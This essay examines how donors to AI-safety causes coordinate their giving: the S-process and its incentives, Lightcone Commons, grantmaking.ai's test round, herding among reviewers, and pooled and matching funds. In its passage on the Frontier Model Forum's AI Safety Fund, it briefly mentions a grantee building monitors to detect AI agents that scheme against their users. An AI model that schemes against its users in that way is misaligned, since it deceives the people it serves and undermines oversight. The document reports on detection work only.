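The S-process also gives recommenders less reason to exaggerate. Under averaging, the first recommender could write 16 instead of 9, which would raise P's average to 5.3 and win P the money. In the S-process the change has no effect, because the software compares each recommender's scores only with that person's other scores. Recommenders therefore don't need to agree on a scale, and they never have. According to Mowshowitz, honest estimates would differ between projects by factors of ten or a hundred, but in his first round nobody entered numbers that far apart, and people mostly ranked the projects.

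### Does the S-process stop free riding?

Ann and Ben, the two donors who each hoped the other would pay, could now act as their own recommenders and enter their scores. Both score the shared project at 5 and their own favourite at 4. The software takes $1,000 from each in turn until the shared project has its $100,000, then sends the rest of their money to their favourites. Each has paid half and ends up with a value of 700. They reach this split without negotiating, which they could not do by guessing what the other would pay.

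The result depends on both funders scoring honestly. If Ann falsely gives the shared project a 3, below her favourite, the software sends all her money to the favourite and charges Ben for the whole shared project. She ends up with 900 and he with 500. The platform makes this easier in one way. The software redistributes the cost as soon as someone changes an entry, so Ann can be sure Ben's money will fill the gap. Ben could protect himself by cutting his own curve off at $50,000, but then he would be misreporting too.

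Mowshowitz saw this temptation firsthand. Several recommenders often liked the same group, and whoever funded it had less left for favourites that nobody else would fund. The temptation was strongest in the last meeting, when everyone could see roughly where the money would go. He says he decided to report his views honestly anyway, and he believes the others did too. A recommender who gamed the process could also lose influence over the money and the chance of another invitation. In 2026 he still thought that people could game the procedure only in ways that others would notice. Habryka concedes that the rule isn't perfect but calls it "good enough."

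In Mowshowitz's first round, in 2021, no single recommender could find enough good projects to use up the whole budget, so funding a shared project took little away from others. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) reports that by 2024 there were more worthy applicants than money, and funding one meant giving up another. Mowshowitz once suggested a partial remedy, which was to fund first whatever most recommenders would fund if each controlled the whole budget. Recommenders could then admit to liking a popular project without losing leverage.

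Lightcone Commons adds a formal promise. Once funders lock in their amounts, they have two months to pay, and the platform bars anyone who doesn't from all future rounds. If one funder changes an amount before locking in, the others may respond, and the round closes only when everyone approves. If these changes and responses went on endlessly, Habryka would settle the matter with a compromise or by removing a funder. But funders may leave at any time before they lock in, so the promise does not stop Ann from understating her interest.

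Honest scores don't solve every case either. If the shared project is worth only 3 per dollar to each of them, both prefer their favourites, and the software gives the shared project nothing. Turn-taking can split the cost of projects that at least one donor would fund alone, but it can't fund projects that are worthwhile only if several donors contribute. The fund has since added a feature that can fund such projects.

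### What the fund has added

The Synthetic Mean Recommender is an imaginary recommender whose curves are an average that counts each real recommender equally. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes its use in that year's round. If Ann and Ben each let it direct $50,000, the shared project would score 3 and each favourite would score 2, because each favourite is worth 4 to one donor and 0 to the other. The shared project would be funded in full, and the donors would reach 500 each instead of 400.

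In the example of projects P and Q, the Synthetic Mean Recommender would put all its money into Q. It therefore offsets the influence of a lone enthusiast, and Tallinn gave it a modest role. In 2025 it directed $3.58 million of the $34.33 million the fund recommended, or about 10%. FAR.AI got about three-quarters of its $919,000 from it, because many recommenders liked FAR.AI but few put it first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute got $1.61 million, nearly all from recommenders on one track and none from the Synthetic Mean Recommender.

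Speculation Grants reduce the long wait by paying projects quickly, and they also secure a place in the next round. Tallinn or an adviser to the fund picks the grantors. When recommenders in a later round recommend money for a group that already has a Speculation Grant, the fund counts that grant towards the total and refills the grantor's budget. Grantors therefore gain by backing projects that recommenders will like, although they do not know who the recommenders will be. Lightcone Commons has a similar system. If a grantor advances a project $10,000, the first $10,000 awarded to the project in a round repays the grantor.

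The 2025 figures allow a partial check on the grantors' judgement. Groups that the recommenders later backed had already received $6.74 million through Speculation Grants, and the recommenders endorsed all but $0.59 million of it. The $0.59 million went to seven groups, including the Center for AI Safety, which had received about $434,000 before the recommenders settled on $289,000. These figures leave out grants to groups that the recommenders rejected outright, so the grantors' full record is probably worse.

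According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a Speculation Grant. Recommenders may add other applications themselves, but rarely do. Habryka plans to drop the Speculation Grant requirement on his platform. When someone from the fund's side pointed out that recommenders can make exceptions, he softened his wording but said he still wouldn't tell applicants that the grant was optional.

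Specialised tracks change who reviews applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a Main Track, a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track. The Freedom Track covers ways to prevent AI from concentrating power, and the Fairness Track covers ways to use AI to help people with little power. Each has three recommenders of its own, while the Main Track has six. In *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (2026), Liron Shapira, a Main Track recommender that year, described the approach to possible applicants as "Let a thousand flowers bloom".

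In practice the tracks have overlapped. In 2025 the fund expected $2 to 4 million to go through each specialised track, but the Freedom Track's recommenders directed $13.99 million and the Fairness Track's only $1.80 million. Applicants who had flagged their projects for the Freedom Track alone received $1.11 million, because recommenders freely backed projects outside their own tracks. The allocations depended on Tallinn's trust in the recommenders and on the recommenders' curves, and the planned budgets had little influence.

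For 2026 the fund added three theme rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, hoping to reach groups that earlier rounds did not support. The self-enhancement round includes raising human intelligence to keep pace with AI. Each theme round has its own recommenders and an estimated $2 to 4 million from Tallinn. The fund planned to announce the results by the end of November, and as of mid-November its website listed only the main round's results.

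### How the rounds have grown

The Survival and Flourishing Fund began in 2019 with about $2 million that Tallinn had given to another charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The table draws mainly on the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and lists totals in millions of dollars.

| Round | Estimate | Total | Notable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | 1–2 | 2.01 | First round |
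| Early 2020 | 0.8–1.5 | 1.82 | |
| Late 2020 | 2.5–3 | 3.63 | |
| Early 2021 | 9–10 | 9.76 | |
| Late 2021 | 8–12 | 9.61 | Mowshowitz's first round |
| Early 2022 | 5–10 | 8.06 | |
| Late 2022 | 8 | 10.00 | |
| Early 2023 | 10 | 21.00 | |
| Late 2023 | 9–21 | 21.29 | Includes $9.62M through Lightspeed Grants |
| 2024 | 5–15 | 19.86 | Three tracks; separate $4.1M round for hardware safeguards on AI |
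| 2025 | 10–20 | 34.92 | First matching pledges |
| 2026 main round | 14–28 | 63.64 | Moskovitz joins Tallinn as a funder |

The 2026 total includes everything the fund expects to pay out in connection with the round, so it is slightly above the $63.13 million in recommendations. The total for every round since late 2022 has exceeded the top of its estimated range. Advocates of pooling would expect this, because funders who can see what an additional dollar would fund may decide to give more. But the fund may also publish cautious estimates, and Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, has become much richer. The totals are consistent with all three explanations.

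The Survival and Flourishing Fund also uses the curves after Tallinn's budget is spent. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists what the recommenders would have funded with more money, so that other donors can fund it.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 results show how two funders split the funding of grants. Tallinn contributed to all 115 main-round grants that the fund listed in mid-November, funding 45 alone and 70 jointly with Moskovitz. The largest recommendation was $3.68 million for Habryka's Lightcone Infrastructure, of which Moskovitz's share was $3.01 million.

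Moskovitz and Tallinn rarely split a grant evenly. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, was to get $896,000 from Moskovitz and $31,000 from Tallinn, while Oath Technologies was to get $243,000 from Moskovitz and $2.73 million from Tallinn. Two funders who trust different recommenders will pay very different shares of the same grant, and final adjustments may widen the gap. The S-process splits costs nearly evenly only when the funders, or the people they trust, rank projects similarly.

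### What recommenders and applicants complain about

Mowshowitz has been a recommender four times and has described the faults of the S-process in more detail than any other supporter. He wrote his longest account after the 2021 round, and in 2026 he still considered its general sections relevant.

Many of Mowshowitz's early complaints concern what applicants learn to do. The software's default curve was a straight line from the first dollar's value down to zero, so applicants could get more by claiming they could use more. Suppose a recommender gives a project's first dollar a 10 and has other uses for money worth 5 per dollar. If the project can use $200,000, its curve falls to 5 when it has $100,000, and its funding stops there. If it persuades the recommender that it could use $400,000, it gets $200,000. Mowshowitz regretted giving too little to the Topos Institute, a mathematics research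 group, partly because it had asked for a reasonable sum. The fund's developers planned to let recommenders draw any falling curve, which would remove the distortion for those who did so.

Reviewers with little time also relied on reputation. Usually one person investigated an application for a few hours, and some applicants won six- or seven-figure grants on very little evidence. Groups had an advantage if people in the room already knew them or if their plans fitted a familiar story. Mowshowitz thought paid assistants should check every applicant before the recommenders started.

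He also worried that a single enthusiast could fund a project that everyone else thought harmful. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can go ahead alone, the most optimistic one decides, so harmful projects proceed too often. Recommenders could not enter negative scores, so the software treated "not very good" and "actively harmful" almost alike. In 2021, a grant to a project on AI's social goals went through despite his strong objection. A milder form of the problem affects the size of grants. The recommenders agreed to fund ALLFED, which plans how to feed people after a nuclear war, but disagreed about how much it could use, and it received the highest of their figures.

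The recommenders at first had a weak veto. One objection would have kept a grant off the public list, though the funder would still have paid it. They unanimously gave it up because not using it would have looked like approval. Mowshowitz proposed letting recommenders enter negative scores that everyone could see. Lightcone Commons, by contrast, has no way to block a grant, on the grounds that people with opposed views will share a platform only if none of them can stop the others. Even without a veto, fear of harm had some effect in 2021, when recommenders dropped several projects after colleagues objected.

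By 2026 the main problem was volume. More than 200 applications remained after Speculation Grants had filtered out the rest. The fund asked each recommender to spend about 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application before any meetings. Mowshowitz spent more than 30 hours, already knew many of the applicants, and still felt short of time. He wrote that the process was "clearly breaking down," although better software and AI tools had helped. He also found it hard to reduce many conflicting considerations to one number, the value of the next dollar.

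The fund requires recommenders to skim every application with a Speculation Grant, but not to evaluate them all. Lightcone Commons does not require even skimming, and Mowshowitz plans to ignore applications there that fall outside his main interests. This saves time, but if every evaluator does the same, nobody may read an unusual project's application. Habryka relies on the 2% fee and active recruitment to bring in enough evaluators with different interests.

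Applicants have found the fund's application form burdensome, especially individuals, who must also find a charity willing to receive the money for them. In reply to an early complaint, someone who worked on the software said that about four individuals had won grants in that round. The same person suggested Speculation Grants as a less demanding way to use trusted people's judgement, but the critic pointed out that applying for one still required the full form.

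A full round at the fund takes six to eight months. Most groups that win a Speculation Grant have their money within a month of approval, so the delay mainly affects groups that need more than a grantor will advance. Lightcone Commons plans a round every three months. For the first, it planned to have recommendations two months after the deadline, compared with five months at the fund in 2026. Lightspeed Grants had hoped to eventually answer most applicants within two weeks.

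## The case for sharing information and leaving the money apart

Funders on Lightcone Commons enter budgets, rank projects and lock in amounts together. A donor who doesn't want to do this may still want to know what an applicant does, who works there and how long its money will last. The answers don't depend on the donor's values, so two donors who disagree completely about a project's worth can use the same description of it. Once somebody has written that description, any number of donors can read it. On this view, funders need to share information but can keep their budgets separate.

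### What grantmaking.ai is for

The most ambitious attempt to put this into practice is grantmaking.ai, a public database of people and groups working to reduce existential risk from AI. In *We're building grantmaking.ai* (April 2026), Matt Brooks, who leads its development, gave the duplicated forms and checks and newcomers' lack of private knowledge as reasons for building it. He also complained that news of most opportunities travels through private emails and chat channels, and that donors have to write to a group to find out whether it still needs money.

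Brooks expected the established funders to absorb much of the new money from AI companies. He thought they were well suited to large grants and to groups they already knew, and he wanted to serve the small projects they miss. If reviewing a project takes 20 hours at $100 an hour, the review costs $2,000, which is 0.1% of a $2 million grant but 10% of a $20,000 one. Five donors who each review the same $20,000 project together spend $10,000, half of what the project receives. Sharing reviews therefore saves the most relative to grant size when grants are small.

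The team builds a first profile of each group from public sources. The group can then claim the profile and add its fundraising goals, how long its money will last and the status of its applications to other funders. Experienced reviewers publish their top picks with reasons, and other users add comments and endorsements. Brooks had in mind donors with $100,000 to $10 million or more and no inside contacts. Someone with $500,000 to give should quickly find about 15 projects that still need money and that several people they trust rate highly.

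He also hoped the site would train grantmakers. People who reviewed well in public would build a track record and might then receive budgets for regranting. Later, AI systems could keep profiles current, sort applications and warn donors when a group was running short of money.

### The $1 million test round

Applicants have little reason to fill in profiles that no donor reads, and donors have little reason to visit an empty database. The grantmaking.ai team got around this by offering grants through the site. At the end of June 2026, *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) announced grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Anton Makiievskyi, who had brought the team together, paid for the round. Manifund handled the payments, so individuals could apply without a legal entity.

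Three people reviewed the applications: Gavin Leech, a co-founder of the research firm Arb Research; Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers; and Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and forecaster who has given away more than $1.5 million of his own money. The team set aside $100,000 for the site's best commenters to regrant as they chose. Applicants agreed to update their page if another funder paid them during the round, which makes it harder to ask a second donor to fill a funding gap that the first has already filled. Grantees also promised a short public progress report every quarter.

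Manifund publishes each donor's balance, payments and open offers, so anyone could follow the results. Around August 5, it listed 18 payments from the round, totaling $557,800, and eight pending offers worth $239,650. The remaining $202,550 may have included the commenters' share. The 26 grants averaged about $31,000, and seven were for the full $50,000. The projects included a postdoc on ways to verify how companies train AI, freedom-of-information requests about AI risks, and a community group in Argentina.

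The first payment went out less than three weeks after the round opened, much sooner than in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, where many applicants asked for far larger sums. The team had aimed to settle everything by July 28 and came fairly close.

All of this money came from Makiievskyi, however. The round showed that three reviewers could give out small grants quickly and in public, but not that independent donors would read the profiles and give because of them, which the case for shared information depends on. Leech is the only recommender named in the grant comments for six of the 18 paid grants, so part of the round worked much like ordinary regranting with public paperwork. Shared information can supply a pooled platform as well as compete with one, since Lightcone Commons imports applications from the database.

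### Lighter ways to share

Funders have tried several steps smaller than building a shared database. The simplest is to let applicants reuse their answers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's older form let charities copy their long answers from an earlier round and update them. Anyone who completes the current form also automatically requests a Speculation Grant. Applicants to grantmaking.ai could paste in what they had written for the fund. This saves applicants time, but each funder still has to read and check everything.

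The Survival and Flourishing Fund also shares applications with other funders. Its older form, the *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, required applicants to let the fund show their whole application to other funders who might be interested. Applicants could choose whether to let reviewers publish their scores and written opinions under the applicant's name. The form also included questions about which funders had turned the applicant down, why the applicant thought they had, and which earlier supporters had stopped or cut their support. Reviewers learned about other funders' decisions this way, but only from the applicant, who had an incentive to present them favorably.

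On Manifund, anyone can read, comment on or fund a proposal, and regrantors often explain their grants on the same site. In the first week of its regranting programme, Manifund reported that a proposal had reached the top of Hacker News, a technology forum, and that seven new small donors had given. The staff took this as support for posting proposals in public. Seven donors in a launch week is weak evidence, though a private application would not have reached any of them.

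Other services publish information about funders. AISafety.com started a newsletter after several people running projects complained about the effort of tracking application windows. According to *New AI safety funding newsletter*, the newsletter lists new and soon-to-close opportunities about twice a month, and a companion database shows all funders, including those closed to applications. Manifund publishes a similar funder bulletin, and its *Trace* collects past grants. Donors can use Trace to see who paid for a project, but not why other funders declined.

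Some donors share opinions only within a private group. One donor who wanted to slow AI development looked for four to six people, each ready to give about $100,000 or more over 2024, to join a monthly call and group chat. Members would compare projects and then donate separately. People can be frank in a group that small, but newcomers need an invitation. The donor also considered using something like the S-process, because a group that only talks still has to decide who pays for the projects everyone likes.

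### Who pays is still open

The builders of grantmaking.ai ran into the same problem in the comments on their round. A volunteer with a full-time job wrote that $5,000 would be useless to him, but he would quit and work on AI safety if enough funders pledged money on condition that others did too. One reply advised him to apply for the smallest amount that would let him quit. Another conceded the site had no explicit way to coordinate pledges, but guessed one donor would pay the whole sum for a good application, because money was more plentiful than great applicants.

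That may well be true of grants under $50,000. It is less convincing for large groups. According to Mowshowitz, many of them were outgrowing the Survival and Flourishing Fund's budget in 2025. A project that needs $5 million from several donors faces the waiting game even if its profile is up to date.

A live profile could even make the waiting worse. If it showed that the shared project had an application pending with Ben, Ann would know whom to wait for, much as GiveWell would have cut its own target for SCI after hearing of another donor's planned gift. If the site showed only money that donors had already committed, Ann and Ben would still rarely fund the same gap twice, and neither would learn so early of the other's interest.

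### Reviews that mislead

When Brooks announced the database, a commenter, Chris Leong, asked how carefully the team had analysed the harm it might do, given that it could affect the whole field. Brooks replied that poor reviews could steer money to harmful projects, public criticism could hurt people, and applicants could game the site or turn it into a popularity contest. He thought all of these "manageable with effort and iteration." Leong said he would send his own concerns privately and perhaps publish them later.

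Weak reviews matter most to the donors the site is meant to serve. Experienced grantmakers can discount them, but newcomers use the site because they lack that judgment. Brooks's remedy is for reviewers to build a public record of thoughtful, well-reasoned reviews over time, but a review of that kind can still be wrong about the project. The quarterly progress reports could provide a better test, since donors can compare a reviewer's predictions with what the grantee did. Even so, most projects in this field will take years to show results, and some will never show clear ones.

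Reviews also go out of date. Mowshowitz has published a long list of charities he thinks worth supporting, which readers can sort by mission, funding needed and his confidence. He warned that he had not had time to investigate every promising applicant and told anyone giving a large sum to do their own research. A year later, in *Giving Tuesday* (2026), he wrote that he had not found time to renew the list, so donors who rely on it see last year's funding needs. Groups can update their own budgets on grantmaking.ai, but only the reviewer can update his opinion of them.

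Popularity is harder to correct for. An applicant with many friends can collect endorsements more easily than a stranger with a better plan, and supporters risk little by endorsing. In the test round, the best commenters could win money to regrant, which gave them some reason to make an effort but also a reason to write whatever the people choosing the winners would like.

### Criticism and secrecy

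In April Brooks promised that all applications, reviews and decisions in the round would be public, but he had not decided how to treat negative comments. He thought they could be useful but risky, and suggested having an AI system screen them or showing them only to verified funders. By June the team had moved towards privacy. Applications were "mostly public", applicants could keep sensitive details private, and donors could ask the team for access to private comments from reviewers and other funders.

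This was probably a sensible retreat, but it gives up part of the original aim. The most valuable opinions become private again, though a newcomer can at least ask the team for access. A public thread is also a poor place to settle serious allegations about a founder. In a discussion of what went wrong with grants from the failed crypto exchange FTX, Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, wished for somewhere to report problems in AI safety. He did not know how to build one without a chilling effect, but thought it was also bad to have none. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund and advises grantmaking.ai, favoured a kind of court for the field.

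Some projects would rather have no attention. Brooks acknowledged that a clear map of the field could help people who want to attack it, and promised to leave out any person or group that asked to be omitted. Such requests may be common. The Long-Term Future Fund paid 327 grants from January 2022 to April 2023, and Asya Bergal counted 52 grantees in that period who had asked for no public report. If a similar share of groups stayed off grantmaking.ai, donors who relied on it would miss about one project in six. The missing projects would probably be concentrated in sensitive areas such as policy work and biosecurity.

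### Why funders hold back their opinions

A grantmaker who publishes a harsh judgement risks starting a public argument, offending the applicant and, if the judgement relies on references, losing the trust of the people who gave them. Most grantmakers therefore say little. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) gives feedback only to applicants it has recommended for funding, so rejected applicants, who most need to know what went wrong, get none. One grantmaker elsewhere offered public feedback to any applicant who asked for it in a comment thread, but would not name rejected applicants without their consent.

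Even generous reviewers publish a one-sided record. Mowshowitz includes only groups he thinks worth considering and removes any group that objects, for any reason. A charity's absence from his list may mean that he dislikes it, never looked at it or removed it at its request. A funder's rejection is ambiguous in the same way.

People speak more candidly when their names are left out. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, printed comments from about five people with relevant experience without saying who wrote which. But readers of such comments can't tell whether a remark comes from someone with a good record or someone with a grudge. This is a serious problem when the remark calls a particular founder incompetent, though it hardly matters for broad questions about strategy.

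Another answer is to share information widely among funders but not with the public. Lightcone Commons lets interested funders read all applications and almost all evaluations before committing any money. A donor could in principle read them, leave the platform and give alone. This private sharing provides most of what information-only advocates want, but someone has to pay the evaluators, and Lightcone Commons does so from fees on grants made through the platform. If many donors read the evaluations and left, the evaluations would suffer from the same free riding as the projects.

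### How reviewers come to copy each other

In a comment on the test round's announcement, Ethan warned that even honest and competent reviewers might anchor on the first few comments or on well-known names. A public discussion could then produce herding, in which people follow each other and add little of their own.

Suppose a project is as likely to be good as bad, and a reviewer judging from the application alone reaches the right verdict 70% of the time. Reviewers post their verdicts one after another and can see the earlier ones. The first two endorse the project. The third reads the application and thinks the project is bad. With two favourable readings and one unfavourable, there is still a 70% chance that the project is good, so the third reviewer sensibly endorses it too. That endorsement adds no new information, so the fourth reviewer is in the same position, as are those who follow.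 Economists call this an information cascade.

If the first two disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the third reviewer starts afresh. The first two are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. The reviewers therefore get stuck on the wrong verdict in 9 out of 58 cases, or about 16%, however many join later. If they wrote their verdicts without seeing each other's, a majority of nine would be wrong about 10% of the time, and a majority of 21 would be wrong less than 3% of the time.

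With only three reviewers, as in the test round, the majority verdict is the same whether they review independently or in sequence. But donors could read too much into agreement. Three independent endorsements would make the project about 93% likely to be good. Three endorsements in sequence provide only as much evidence as two independent ones, which would make it about 84% likely, and a donor looking at the page cannot tell which kind they are.

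Real reviewers give reasons as well as verdicts, which helps because later reviewers can check those reasons and reject them. A careful reviewer can also say where an opinion came from. When Joel Becker gave $150,000 to a Sydney research group, he wrote on Manifund that his view was "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues" and named one of them, so readers know not to count the two opinions as independent. But reviewers also copy each other for worse reasons than those in the example, such as lack of time or reluctance to contradict somebody famous.

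Sealed first reviews would remove most of the problem. Each reviewer submits a score and reasons before seeing anyone else's. Once all the reviews are in, the reviewers read and debate them and can change their scores, and the site keeps both the original and revised scores. Ethan proposed collecting initial views privately because comparing them with later ones would show when discussion improves decisions and when it only makes people agree. In a reply dated July 21 under *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, Brooks wrote that the team had considered hiding reviewers' scores from each other, had decided against it for that round and might do it in future.

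Sealing reviews until all of them are in can slow a round, because several people have to read each application and the decision has to wait for the slowest. That is awkward when the round promises decisions within weeks and sometimes relies on a single reviewer. The rule is also easier to impose on three appointed reviewers than on a crowd of commenters, although the site could hide the thread from users until they had posted their own view. Sealing can't hide an applicant's reputation or stop reviewers who know each other from talking before they write.

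## The case for joining one well-staffed funder

Donors who share reviews still have to read them, decide which reviewers to believe and agree on who pays. They can delegate all of that work by giving through an organisation that already employs grantmakers. The case for doing so is that evaluation has economies of scale, so each dollar costs less to place well as the total grows.

### What a shared staff saves

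Suppose a grantmaker costs $200,000 a year and needs a year to learn a field. After that, assessing one $200,000 grant takes $4,000 of the grantmaker's time. A donor with $2 million who hires one pays $200,000 for the year of learning and $40,000 for assessing ten grants, or 12% of the money. Ten such donors who combine their $20 million need two grantmakers. The learning costs $400,000 and assessing 100 grants costs another $400,000, or 4% of the money. A donor with $10 million who hires one grantmaker also spends 4%, so the saving from pooling matters most to people who give a few million dollars or less.

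Another argument for a shared fund, besides staff time, is that it hears about small projects that lone donors miss, as EA Funds argued when it launched the Transformative AI Fund. Lone donors tend to find groups with communications staff and good connections, which least need another dollar. People who have read thousands of applications can also spot gaps and tell a new grantee what usually goes wrong. EA Funds concedes that some well-connected donors may find better projects on their own.

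Dalal's *Collaboratives as a Philanthropic Asset Class* compares pooled funds with mutual funds, since most investors leave the choice of companies to specialists. But a mutual fund reports its returns, so investors can leave a bad manager. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) pointed out that philanthropists have no single measure of success and get poor feedback on their choices. Donors therefore have to pick a fund largely on trust.

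Full-time staff may not choose better grants, either. Caleb Parikh led the Long-Term Future Fund, which relied on people who spent most of their time on research or running organisations and only a minority on grants. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, he doubted that "evaluator hours" were the main limit on spending billions well. He thought full-time grantmakers have too little contact with the work to develop deep views, and so lack the conviction to back good ideas that others look down on. EA Funds drew the opposite lesson from its Animal Welfare Fund, which set an ambitious strategy and raised a lot of money after it hired a full-time leader and team. However, fundraising success is weak evidence of which kind of grantmaker picks better projects.

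### Coefficient Giving's pooled funds

Good Ventures has no staff of its own. Tuna and Moskovitz instead worked with GiveWell to set up the team that became Coefficient Giving. In an interview for Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna said they had always meant the team's research and recommendations to be "shared infrastructure" for any donor with similar principles. Once staff have worked out whether a cause deserves money, telling a second donor takes little extra work. For years the team was busy with Good Ventures' money, and it took on more donors as the foundation neared its target rate of spending.

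Coefficient Giving models its pooled funds, which it calls multidonor funds, on the Lead Exposure Action Fund, which fights lead poisoning. Its *Multidonor funds* describes how the staff built that fund. They studied how much harm lead does and how little other donors spent on the problem. With GiveWell, they then made small test grants, for example to remove lead from spices in South Asia and from paint in Malawi. These did better than expected, so the staff wrote a four-year plan and recruited 12 partners, who committed over $125 million. One donor had already chosen lead independently and suggested the pool. By Coefficient's figures, annual funding for the problem rose from under $15 million to over $70 million in the fund's first year.

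Reducing lead exposure suits a pooled fund well because researchers can measure lead in people's blood, so donors can see whether the level falls. Nobody can measure a small drop in the chance of a catastrophe. Coefficient says it relies more on qualitative comparisons for goals of this kind, such as preventing bioterrorism, and outside donors find those comparisons harder to check.

In November 2025 Coefficient turned all its programmes into funds that outside donors can join. Coefficient's staff choose the grants, and each fund has its own page listing the donors who agree to be named (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025). An AI safety donor can now join the Navigating Transformative AI Fund, which made 189 grants worth $324.3 million in 2025, according to Manifund. But when Coefficient changed its name, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had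 given more than $300 million in two years, mostly to global health causes that Coefficient recommended.

### Shared research, separate money

For AI safety, Coefficient Giving mostly helps donors give independently, partly because many grantees need a mix of funders. It also wants other funders to catch its mistakes.

Coefficient Giving offers donors a menu of vetted grants and lets them make the final choice. The service is free and aimed at people who give at least $250,000 a year. By October 2025, Coefficient was advising more than 20 AI safety donors. Its staff spend thousands of hours a year assessing grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *Partner With Us*, and through the menu a new donor can use that work without handing over any money. Most of the savings from shared evaluation therefore do not require a pooled fund.

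When donors keep their money separate, they again wait for one another to give, unless the adviser tells each donor how much the others are giving. Even a project that advisers endorse can stay short of money. Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, told potential donors that Longview and Coefficient had both evaluated and endorsed it and were pitching it to their donors, but it was still asking the public for more money.

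### Other pooled funds

Several smaller funds pool money for AI safety, and they differ a good deal in who makes the choices.

| Fund | Money | Who runs the grantmaking |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | More than $30M raised since 2023 | One manager, JueYan Zhang |
| Long-Term Future Fund (closing) | Just under $35M granted since 2017 | Mostly part-time managers who work in the field |
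| Transformative AI Fund | About $1M to start | A new full-time team |
| Alignment Project | More than £27M | The UK's AI Security Institute, with an expert advisory board |
| AI Safety Fund | More than $10M | The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body |

Each of Longview Philanthropy's funds covers one subject, such as frontier AI, digital sentience or nuclear weapons policy, and Longview's grantmakers choose the projects. Longview sends its fund reports privately to donors so that it can back confidential or riskier work. It also helps major donors plan their giving. Separate funds let donors trust an adviser's judgement on some subjects but not others. For example, one commenter on Longview's description endorsed its Frontier AI Fund but not its Digital Sentience Fund.

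The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund specialises in making grants quickly, and had committed to more than 150 when Manifund published *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*. JueYan Zhang, who makes grants for the fund, is also a speculation grantor for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang*. Donors who give through both funders therefore rely partly on the same person's judgement.

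The Long-Term Future Fund shows how much a pooled fund depends on a few people. Its managers wanted to move on to other work, and Parikh argued that a new team should not inherit the name because the fund's record reflected the managers' judgement. The fund had about $3.7 million left. About $0.9 million will seed the Transformative AI Fund, which plans to keep making small grants, typically of less than $150,000. The managers will direct the other $2.8 million, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, a neutral platform.

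Governments and companies have pooled money too. The Alignment Project pays for research on making advanced AI systems behave as their developers intend. In February 2026, the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the project's £27 million. The other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, an Australian government department, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which is itself a pooled fund. Researchers also get computing power and advice from scientists at the UK's AI Security Institute, which planned to open a second round in the summer of 2026.

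Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. They paid into its AI Safety Fund along with Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations. The fund gave one group of 11 grantees more than $5 million, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One of them, Apollo Research, is building monitors to detect AI agents that scheme against their users. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund until the institute announced its own closure in June 2025, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The Forum now manages the fund itself, so researchers who want to test whether a member company's models are dangerous apply to that company's industry body. In the Alignment Project, by contrast, a government institute stands between the companies that donate and the researchers.

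Small donors currently have few funds to choose from. Giving What We Can, which recommends funds to ordinary donors, used to send money for catastrophic risks to the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, but both are closing. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements in 2026 and that only one, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, was ready for evaluation. Giving What We Can will hold at least some of the money it has received since October until it finishes more evaluations in early 2027.

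### When a cap works like a match

A large funder can also attract other donors by limiting its own share. Suppose a policy group can use $2 million a year. Good Ventures would fill whatever gap other donors leave, but it never gives more than half of what the group raises.

| Other donors give | Good Ventures gives | The group has |
|---|---|---|
| $0.6M | $0.6M | $1.2M |
| $0.7M | $0.7M | $1.4M |
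| $1.0M | $1.0M | $2.0M |
| $1.3M | $0.7M | $2.0M |

Until other donors have given $1 million, each dollar they give lets Good Ventures add a dollar. After that, the group has all the money it needs, and each additional outside dollar replaces one from Good Ventures, which is called funging. Without the cap, Good Ventures would fill whatever gap remained, so every outside dollar would replace one of its own.

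A funder that pays at most a share *s* of a grantee's budget adds *s*/(1 − *s*) dollars for each outside dollar, which is 50 cents if the cap is a third and $4 if it is 80%. Coefficient describes a looser match, in which an outside dollar brings in roughly one dollar from Good Ventures because grantees have their own targets for their mix of donors. It has also occasionally offered formal one-for-one matches.

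Good Ventures' matching dollar comes out of its other grants, though. Suppose a dollar does 1 unit of good in the last grant Good Ventures makes and *v* units in the policy group. An outside dollar adds two dollars to the group and takes one from that last grant, so it achieves 2*v* − 1 units. If the group is only as good as the last grant (*v* = 1), the match adds nothing. The outside dollar achieves 2 units if *v* is 1.5 and 5 units if *v* is 3.

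Coefficient says it can typically point outside donors to grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. One-for-one matching could explain the whole range if the recommended groups were 1.5 to 3 times as good as the marginal grant. But Coefficient gives no breakdown, and it has other reasons for the estimate, such as that Good Ventures won't fund some groups.

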